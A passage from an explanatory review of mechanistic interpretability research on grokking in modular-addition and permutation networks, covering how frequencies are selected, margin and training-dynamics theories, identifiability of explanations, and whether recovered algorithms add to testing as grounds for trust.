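where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay. The relationship with weight decay held closely, with an R² of 0.97. But forecasts for 60 seeds were off by 34.6% on average, or about 3,500 steps for a delay of 10,000.

The group's two accounts are also hard to reconcile. In the entropy experiments, the overall size of the weights rose during memorisation and then levelled off, but the delay law requires that size to be smaller after generalisation than after memorisation.

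Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, come closest to using the algorithm to forecast when a network will generalise. They worked mainly with the permutation group S5. Before training, they calculated which part of the embedding space a network needs in order to use an irrep that can tell all the permutations apart. The smallest such part has 16 of the 120 dimensions, so a random starting embedding has about 13% of its squared norm there.

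They then rotated the starting embeddings to place a larger share in this part, and the networks generalised sooner. Rotating towards a random part of the same size made no difference. Before seeing the data, the researchers had listed five possible formulas for the relationship. The one that fitted best was

generalisation step = t₀ + C × (starting share)^(−p)

where t₀, C and p are constants to fit, and p is not the modulus. Fitted only to the rotated networks, it forecast that ordinary networks would generalise at step 63,158. The median for 20 networks was 64,050, an error of 1.4%.

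The forecast was accurate only for the median. Individual networks took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps, so the forecast was more than twice the actual time for the fastest and about 60% too short for the slowest. The formula cannot explain these differences, because nearly all random embeddings start with about the same share. The formula also needs data from other training runs, and its fitted exponent changed from 3.2 to 4.4 with a second set of seeds.

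Jeong and colleagues were more successful at predicting when networks would fail. A network whose embedding contains only the sign irrep can only narrow the answer down to 60 permutations, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1/60. They calculated such limits for 163 combinations of group, task and restricted embedding, and final accuracy was within 3.0% of the limit on average. These are forecasts before training, but they follow from the information missing from the input, so they would hold for any algorithm.

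The sign irrep also helps explain the delay in ordinary S5 networks. At step 10,000, it made up 96% of the part of the logits that reflects the group's structure, although it cannot solve the task. The standard irrep, which can solve it, overtook the sign irrep only shortly before the networks generalised.

The same calculation would be less informative for addition modulo 113. Every frequency distinguishes all 113 numbers, so there are 56 equally small targets, and the calculation gives no reason to expect one over another.

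## Can one predict which frequencies a network will use?

The Clock and Pizza formulas work with almost any set of frequencies, so the algorithm determines the form of the solution but not which frequencies training will select. At p = 59 there are 29 frequencies to choose from. Most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained used three to five of them, which allows about 146,000 possible sets. Across the networks, the key frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the 29 values.

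The even spread follows from a symmetry of the task. If we relabel every number by doubling it modulo 59, sums remain correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but a wave of frequency k in the new labels is a wave of frequency 2k in the old ones. Multiplying by other numbers can turn any frequency into any other. The starting weights and the training pairs are random, so nothing in the set-up favours one labelling. Every frequency is therefore equally likely before we know the random seed.

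The same argument limits forecasts of the whole set. Relabelling turns any set of three to five frequencies into 28 other sets that are just as likely, so someone who knows only the algorithm, the architecture and the training settings has at most a 1 in 29 chance of naming the right set. A better forecast has to use something specific to the run, such as its starting weights or its training pairs. Yip and colleagues' random seeds changed both, so their results don't show which matters more.

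### What the largest margin implies

*Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) predicts a network's features by finding the network that, for a given size of weights, has the largest margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If training tends towards that network, one can work out the features without following the training.

Their theorem is about a network with one layer of neurons that square their input. As *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* points out, it also requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113.

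A simpler calculation shows why a neuron should use a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that, while the weights are small, lowering the ordinary loss is nearly the same as raising the average margin, which compares the right answer's logit with the mean of all the logits. For each frequency k, let α_k be the size of the wave in a neuron's input weights and β_k the size of the wave in its output weights. The neuron's contribution to the average margin is then proportional to

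Σ α_k² β_k cos D_k

where D_k is the misalignment, which is twice the input offset minus the output offset.

No term in this sum mixes two frequencies. A neuron with a fixed amount of input and output weight therefore contributes most when all of that weight is in one frequency with no misalignment. Splitting the weight evenly between two frequencies would reduce the contribution to 71% of that maximum. But every frequency enters the sum in the same way, so the sum doesn't determine which one the neuron should use.

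Using many frequencies tends to increase the smallest margin, which is the one that matters for the network as a whole. Suppose the coefficients in the Clock formula add up to 1, so the right answer scores 1. Each cosine sums to zero over all p answers, so the wrong answers average −1/(p − 1). The highest-scoring wrong answer must score at least this average, so the margin is at most p/(p − 1). A network reaches this limit only if all the wrong answers tie, which requires using every frequency with equal weight. At p = 113 the limit is about 1.009, while Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies, equally weighted, give a margin of 0.48.

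*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* compares idealised networks with 128 neurons at p = 23, all with the same weight sizes. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and less than 10⁻¹⁴ with all eleven. A trained network with 512 neurons and no trainable embedding also used all eleven.

Margin maximisation therefore correctly predicts single-frequency neurons, but it suggests far more frequencies than transformers normally use. One possible reason is that the theorem measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas weight decay penalises the squares. A squaring neuron's output also grows with the cube of its size, so dividing the same output among more neurons leaves the theorem's measure unchanged. Dividing it equally among eight neurons instead of using one, however, doubles the weight-decay penalty. The theorem's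 network also has no trainable embedding.

### A race inside each neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also follows a neuron through training to find out which frequency it will adopt. The analysis again assumes squaring neurons, training on every pair and small starting weights, but each neuron now starts with every frequency instead of just one. While the weights are small, the network gives nearly equal probability to every answer, so each neuron changes almost as if it were alone. The frequencies within a neuron also evolve separately. For each one,

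dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper's main text prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its derivation gives a plus.)

According to the first two equations, a frequency's waves grow if its misalignment is below 90 degrees and shrink if it is above. The third equation moves the misalignment towards zero, which produces the doubled offsets.

Each frequency grows independently of the others, although the researchers describe this as competition. The growth rate depends on products of the two sizes, α and β, so doubling both makes them grow four times as fast. A short lead in time therefore becomes a large difference in size.

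For example, suppose two frequencies in one neuron start with waves of the same size, one misaligned by 20 degrees and the other by 70. Solving the equations gives the values below, where size is the output wave's size relative to its starting size.

| Size of first frequency | Its misalignment | Size of second frequency | Its misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 1 | 70° |
| 2 | 1.4° | 1.6 | 7.7° |
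| 10 | 0.01° | 4.3 | 0.3° |
| 100 | Below 0.01° | 7.0 | 0.1° |

Both frequencies soon become well aligned, but the first is slightly ahead and its lead keeps growing. In the equations, the first frequency becomes infinitely large when the second is only about 7.5 times its starting size. The equations stop applying to a real network before then, because large weights make the answers' probabilities unequal.

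The paper proves that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability when p is large. But when there are many frequencies, the two with the smallest misalignments can grow at nearly the same rate. At p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and the two smallest misalignments would average about 3 and 6 degrees. Two such frequencies would stay within a factor of two of each other in size until the larger had grown more than a thousandfold. The forecast would be reliable only if the approximations remained accurate throughout that growth.

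In ordinary random weights, the frequencies start at different sizes, and the equations imply that size often matters more than alignment. Doubling the starting size of a frequency's waves halves the time before it grows rapidly, whereas increasing its misalignment from 20 to 70 degrees lengthens that time by only about 11%. The second frequency in the example would therefore win if both its waves started more than about 11% larger. Starting sizes typically vary by about half their average, so a forecast based on alignment alone would often be wrong.

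The researchers illustrate the race between frequencies with one neuron, in which the eventual winner started with relatively large waves and a small misalignment. They also mapped how large a frequency's waves became after 10,000 steps from different starting points. As expected, waves that started larger and less misaligned ended up larger. These results support the mechanism, but they don't show for what share of neurons one could predict the winner.

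Ordinary training also departs from the assumptions of the proof. The researchers found that training was often unstable with squaring neurons, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew the rest, so they used rectifiers in their main experiments. Rectifiers mix the frequencies slightly. After 30,000 steps, one neuron that began with only frequency 1 had developed small waves of frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights.

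Leaving pairs out of training also disturbs the competition between frequencies. When a network trained on 75% of the pairs had memorised them, its neurons already had a leading frequency, but they also had noise at other frequencies, which weight decay later removed. A prediction for a network that groks would have to account for the missing pairs.

### A neuron that never settles on one frequency

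*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* gives an example in which no frequency becomes dominant. The network has one ReLU neuron and is trained on the full addition table without weight decay. The neuron is initially active only for the pair (0, 0), and it makes the right answer, 0, less likely because its output weight for that answer is negative.

Training can correct this by raising that output weight or by making the neuron less active. If the output weight starts negative enough, the neuron's activity reaches zero first. It then outputs zero for every pair, so it receives no gradient and its weights stop changing.

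The frozen weights are flat except for a spike at 0, which contains every frequency at equal strength. Each frequency accounts for 2/(p − 1) of the variation in the weights, or less than 2% at p = 113. The paper's appendix describes another kind of neuron, which stays active but memorises a single table entry. Its weights also end up with all frequencies equally strong.

The counterexample differs from the proof about competing frequencies in three ways:

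- **The activation function.** A rectifier is silent for all negative inputs, so the neuron can switch off for every pair. A squaring neuron is silent only when its input is exactly zero.
- **The average input weight.** The proof assumes that the input weights average zero, in which case a neuron can't be active for only one pair. In the counterexample, a negative average keeps the neuron silent for all the others.
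- **The starting alignment.** The proof draws each frequency's offsets at random. At the counterexample's central starting point, all frequencies have waves of the same size and a misalignment of 180 degrees, so they are exactly tied.

Small starting weights don't prevent the problem, since the construction works at any scale. The margin theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, so it doesn't cover this construction.

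The paper proves that such starts have a positive probability under random Gaussian weights, which refutes the claim that an initially active neuron almost surely ends up with a single frequency. But the probability can be extremely small. The first construction requires that at most one of the 113 pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on activate the neuron, and each pair does so independently with probability one half. The chance of such a start at p = 113 is therefore below 1 in 10³¹.

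The result doesn't cover the Adam optimiser, training on small batches, or activation functions that are positive everywhere. It also does little to undermine forecasts for whole networks, because a dead neuron adds nothing to the logits. Someone forecasting a network's key frequencies would need to know which neurons die, but not which frequencies are in their frozen weights.

### Deriving the waves from the training data

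The account of competing frequencies starts by describing the weights as sums of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead derives the waves from statistics of the training data, which it calls probability signatures.

The simplest signature is the probability of each answer given a. In the full addition table, every answer is equally likely given a alone, so this signature provides no training signal. The joint signature is the probability of each combination of b and the answer, given a. If a = 3, the answer is always b shifted by 3. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape and size under every such shift, changing only their offset. The approximate training equations therefore split into a separate group for each frequency when the weights are written as waves.

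The same method predicts the patterns for other tasks. The researchers applied it to XOR, an operation that compares the binary digits of two numbers, using the numbers 0 to 63. The joint signatures pointed to Hadamard patterns, which consist only of +1s and −1s. In a trained network, the neurons that grew each concentrated on a single Hadamard pattern. The method doesn't require the starting weights, but it predicts only the family of patterns, not which one a neuron will learn.

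The derivation also implies that the activation function needs a second-order term, like the x² in a squaring neuron. Tanh has none, and the researchers' tanh networks did badly on held-out pairs. But Swaroop's tanh networks added almost perfectly, so the rule doesn't hold in general. The derivation assumes small weights, and other terms matter once the weights grow.

In this account, weight decay keeps shrinking all the waves, so a neuron grows only if one of its frequencies starts growing rapidly early enough. When the researchers trained networks with 2,000 neurons at p = 113, most of the neurons shrank to almost nothing. The few that grew mostly concentrated on one frequency. The starting weights therefore affect both which frequency a neuron ends up with and whether it grows.

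*Probability-Signature Dynamics* also tests how well the starting weights predict a neuron's frequency. It compares a real network with the simplified training equations, both run from the same starting weights. The network had 50 neurons with GELU, a smooth relative of the rectifier, and trained on the full table for p = 7. About half the neurons settled on a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations gave the same frequency for 93% of these.

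With three frequencies at p = 7, guessing would be right only a third of the time. The agreement is good evidence for the mechanism, but the test was small. About 25 neurons settled, so the equations were wrong for about two of them. With 56 frequencies, the leading ones would often be closer together, so small errors in the equations could more easily change which frequency a neuron settles on. The test also used the full table, so it didn't cover the case where pairs are missing.

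### From one neuron to a whole network

Reliably predicting each neuron's frequency separately still wouldn't explain why transformers use so few frequencies. If each of the 512 neurons in one of Yip and colleagues' networks were independently assigned one of the 29 frequencies at random, each frequency would get about 18 neurons on average, and the chance of even one going unused would be less than one in a million. Most of these networks use only three to five frequencies, so the neurons' frequencies can't be independent.

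In a transformer, the neurons may influence one another's frequencies through the trainable embedding. They all read from it, so a wave that grows there gives every neuron a stronger input at that wave's frequency. If one frequency is slightly stronger than the others across the network, more neurons could then adopt it. This would fit McCracken and colleagues' finding that networks with a trainable embedding use far fewer frequencies. Predicting the frequencies of such a network would require modeling the embedding and all the neurons together, but the equations treat each neuron separately.

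Even the forecast for one neuron requires all of its starting weights. At p = 113, a neuron in a network without an embedding has 113 input and 113 output weights, and one needs the starting values of all 226 to calculate the size and misalignment of its 56 frequencies. The theory specifies what to calculate from these values, but the values belong to the weight-level description and change with every seed.

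## What does a recovered algorithm add to testing as a ground for trust?

Knowing the algorithm could give researchers a reason to trust a trained network's sums beyond the evidence from testing, even though it doesn't tell them which frequencies a new network will use. How much it adds depends on whether they want to trust one output, the network's performance on the whole task, or other networks trained in the same way.

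### What the algorithm could add

Suppose someone tests a network with p = 113 on 300 randomly chosen held-out pairs, and it gets them all right. Luck can't explain this, since a guess has only a 1 in 113 chance of being right. The result also gives 95% confidence that the network gets fewer than 1% of the held-out pairs wrong, which is at most about 89 of roughly 8,900. But the test doesn't show why the network succeeds on pairs it never trained on, or which pairs it might still get wrong.

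The algorithm explains why the network succeeds on held-out pairs. It adds angles, using the same 113 points on the same circles for a new pair as for a training pair, so we should expect it to work on both. A network that had only memorised its training pairs would have no way to work out the answer for a new one.

The algorithm also supports claims about inputs unlike the tested ones. If every tested pair had b below 60, the test results would give no statistical assurance about b = 100. But checking that the embedding puts 100 at the right place on each circle would give some reason to expect correct sums. Checking every number this way takes 113 checks, while testing every pair takes 12,769. And if a network's logits depended only on the sum modulo 113, as the Clock formula implies, testing one pair for each remainder would show whether the network is correct on all pairs. Real networks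 follow the formula only approximately, so these inferences are not guarantees.

Sometimes the algorithm also shows where to look for errors. In the Pizza network with circles at k = 17, 3 and 44, 354 of the 3,481 pairs are weak, so a tester who could run only about a tenth of the table would do well to start with them. Clock has no weak pairs, so it doesn't help a tester choose where to start in this way.

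### The argument from grasping a principle

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a more ambitious case. They argue that the modular-addition network has grasped a principle, in these steps:

1. To understand something is to grasp how facts connect, not just to have the facts. In the highest form, which they call principled understanding, one procedure replaces a stock of memorised cases.
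2. The network received only examples, such as 55 + 71 = 13 modulo 113, and never the rule. At first it memorised them.
3. It then developed a compact circuit that adds by rotating points on circles. Ablations at different stages of training traced how this circuit took over from the memorised answers.
4. The circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. The trigonometric identities behind it are true. It unifies many sums under one principle, which compresses them, and it extends to new cases. It also has signs of justification: wide scope, consistent use and a preference for simplicity, which comes from weight decay.
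5. The circuit therefore does the work of principled understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz connect understanding with trust, arguing that covering many facts with a few principles supports robust prediction, and that this is what ultimately warrants trust. For modular addition, their argument would give a reason to trust the network beyond its record of correct answers.

The argument partly depends on testing, because the evidence that the circuit extends to new cases is the network's accuracy on held-out pairs, which the tests had already established. The truth of the identities adds little, because the network's weights only approximate them, and the five-cosine formula leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained.

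The principle is also narrow. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding "crystallized" because the circuit stays fixed once training ends. A person who understood addition modulo 113 could also add modulo 114, but the network would need further training to do so. Any trust the principle justifies is therefore limited to addition modulo 113.

A network can also contain a principle without acting on it. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, the weights of Swaroop's networks held a method that added most held-out pairs correctly, but the networks got nearly all held-out pairs wrong. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar problem in language models. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but circuits that respond to its content can outweigh it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Beckmann and Queloz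 conclude that whatever understanding a language model has cannot ground the trust we give to minds that rely on fewer principles.

### More than one explanation can fit

The case for trust also assumes that researchers have found the right algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence single out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

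They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to build XOR from simpler operations is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1. The researchers counted 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR using AND, OR and negation.

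They then tried two common strategies for finding an explanation:

- **Circuit first.** The researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activity, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations for each sub-network, or more than 45,000 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed those neurons' states and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different placements between them.

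Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

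The researchers could not search a large network in full, so they trained one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched only its last few layers. They found 3,209 sub-networks there that each did the same job as those layers.

The problem is probably milder for modular addition than for XOR. XOR has only four inputs, so an intermediate value is a list of four 0s and 1s, which many neurons could match by coincidence. A wave in a + b has to match the network's activity on 12,769 input pairs. Still, rival explanations have fitted much of the same evidence in this field. Three teams gave different explanations of networks trained on permutations, and the Clock formula fitted the logits of a Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did.

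Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control a system. This reply works for inputs that have already been tested. All 85 sub-networks give the same four answers, so it makes no difference which one we choose. The reply is weaker for untested inputs and altered networks, where two explanations that fit the existing evidence can make different predictions. Those are the cases in which the algorithm was supposed to add something to testing.

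Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. In these experiments, more than one candidate remained after selecting for simplicity, and the researchers doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it has one more node.

### Holding explanations to formal standards

Stricter standards could rule out more of the rival explanations. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a set of axioms that an explanation should satisfy and applies four of them to the modular-addition network.

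The axioms apply to a network divided into consecutive components and an explanation divided into the same number of steps. An abstraction function, α, translates the network's activations into the explanation's variables, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. A concretisation function, γ, translates those variables back into activations. Each axiom requires two results to agree with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution.

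| Axiom | The two results that must agree |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state after component i, and the explanation's state after carrying out steps 1 to i from the original input |
| 2. Component equivalence | The network's translated state after component i, and the result of applying step i to the network's translated state just before it |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network's usual output, and its output when steps 1 to i replace its first i components |
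| 4. Component replaceability | The network's usual output, and its output when step i replaces only component i |

In symbols, the first axiom is

Pr[α_i(network's first i components applied to x) = explanation's first i steps applied to α_0(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

Axioms 1 and 3 are included because errors can build up from step to step. If each step satisfies Axiom 2 with an error of 1%, the first ten steps together could still be wrong on up to 10% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues had given evidence similar to what Axioms 2 and 4 require, but none for Axioms 1 and 3.

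Tests of the axioms about internal states can also rank explanations in the opposite order from tests of the output. Palumbo and colleagues trained another transformer to decide whether ten either/or conditions on five true-or-false variables could all hold at once, then compared two explanations of its neurons. The simpler explanation described the neurons' states less accurately, with an ε of 0.309 compared with 0.182 for the more detailed one. But when each explanation replaced the corresponding part of the network, the simpler one had the lower ε for the final output, 0.003 compared with 0.013.

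For modular addition, they divided Nanda and colleagues' network into three components: the embedding, the attention heads together with the neurons' input weights, and the output weights. These correspond to Clock's steps of encoding the inputs, adding the angles and scoring the answers. They fitted α and γ as linear maps on the training pairs.

The explanation satisfied all four axioms with an ε of 0.000335. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and it corresponds to zero failures on the roughly 8,940 held-out pairs.

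However, the result for the first two axioms depends on what counts as agreement, because the sines and cosines in a real network never match a formula exactly. The researchers rounded the encoded inputs to three decimal places. For the summed angles, they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on the final answers of the network and the explanation. When they instead rounded the summed angles to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, the worst possible value.

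A network can fail this test completely, with an ε of 1, and still contain approximately the right waves. The state contains ten numbers, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, and all ten have to round to the same values. Nanda and colleagues found that single waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance along the matching directions, which implies typical errors of about 0.1 to 0.2. By a rough calculation, errors of that size would leave almost no pair with all ten numbers in agreement.

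The more lenient test counts two internal states as equal whenever they lead to the same answers, so it adds little to comparing the answers. A Pizza network might pass even if it is described by Clock's steps, because the factor that separates the two formulas seldom changes which answer scores highest. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of comparison limits how well Axioms 1 and 2 can check a network's internal behaviour, and that the axioms may not be sufficient in every case.

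The result is therefore good evidence that Clock's steps can replace the network's own without changing its answers. It is weaker evidence that the network carries out those steps internally, which someone would need to know to trust the network on inputs outside the tested distribution.

### Beyond a table that anyone can check

People don't need a recovered algorithm to trust a modular-addition network's outputs, because they can test all 12,769 input pairs. Checking the axioms takes more work, since it involves running the network on thousands of pairs with different parts of the network replaced. Recovered algorithms would matter more for trust if researchers could find them in the same way for tasks with too many inputs to test.

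In a later self-review, posted in the comments on his original write-up with Lieberum, Nanda calls his techniques "super specific" to modular addition and not very useful on real models. He thinks the work was mainly valuable as proof that researchers can recover a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network. He also says that people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model, and that some details of the addition network remained unexplained. But he hoped the work would prove relevant to how language models add.

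That hope has partly come true. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as Clock combines angles. To test the representation in GPT-J, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with ones from the right sum. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Using a fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a general statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. This is strong evidence that the helix carries much of the information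 GPT-J uses to add. But they ran these tests only on sums that the model gets right, and GPT-J gets 19.5% of the 10,000 sums wrong, so the results don't show whether the account can predict its errors. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on three of five other numerical tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. Researchers can test all 10,000 sums directly, but that wouldn't cover every text in which a language model might have to add.

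### One output, or a network nobody has tested

The algorithm can help show how the network reached a particular answer. If removing the key frequencies changes the answer, the network was probably relying on them and not on a memorised answer. This could be useful to someone who can't check the answer independently. In modular addition, though, anyone can check by hand that 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113.

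A recovered algorithm seems more likely to add to testing when the goal is to predict other networks trained in the same way, because even a complete test of one network doesn't show how a network trained from another random seed will turn out. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks used the same trigonometric procedure, but with so small a sample, up to 45% of such networks could still use a different one, at 95% confidence.

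Larger samples of networks show that the details of the learned algorithm often vary. Nearly half of Wu and colleagues' networks for permutations of five positions did not fit the full explanation, and Nguyen found the expected mechanism in only about 80% of random seeds. We therefore can't trust a new network's outputs by assuming it learned the same algorithm in every detail. Someone who needs a reliable adder can test each new network on the full addition table, and testing many networks also gives a direct estimate of how often training fails.

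An algorithm recovered from one kind of network can even lead someone to a wrong prediction about another. Swaroop trained networks with tanh neurons from the start, and they added almost perfectly. Someone who knew the Pizza algorithm might have expected them to fail, because it explains why a trained network fails when x³ replaces its rectifiers, and tanh, like x³, reverses its sign when its input does.
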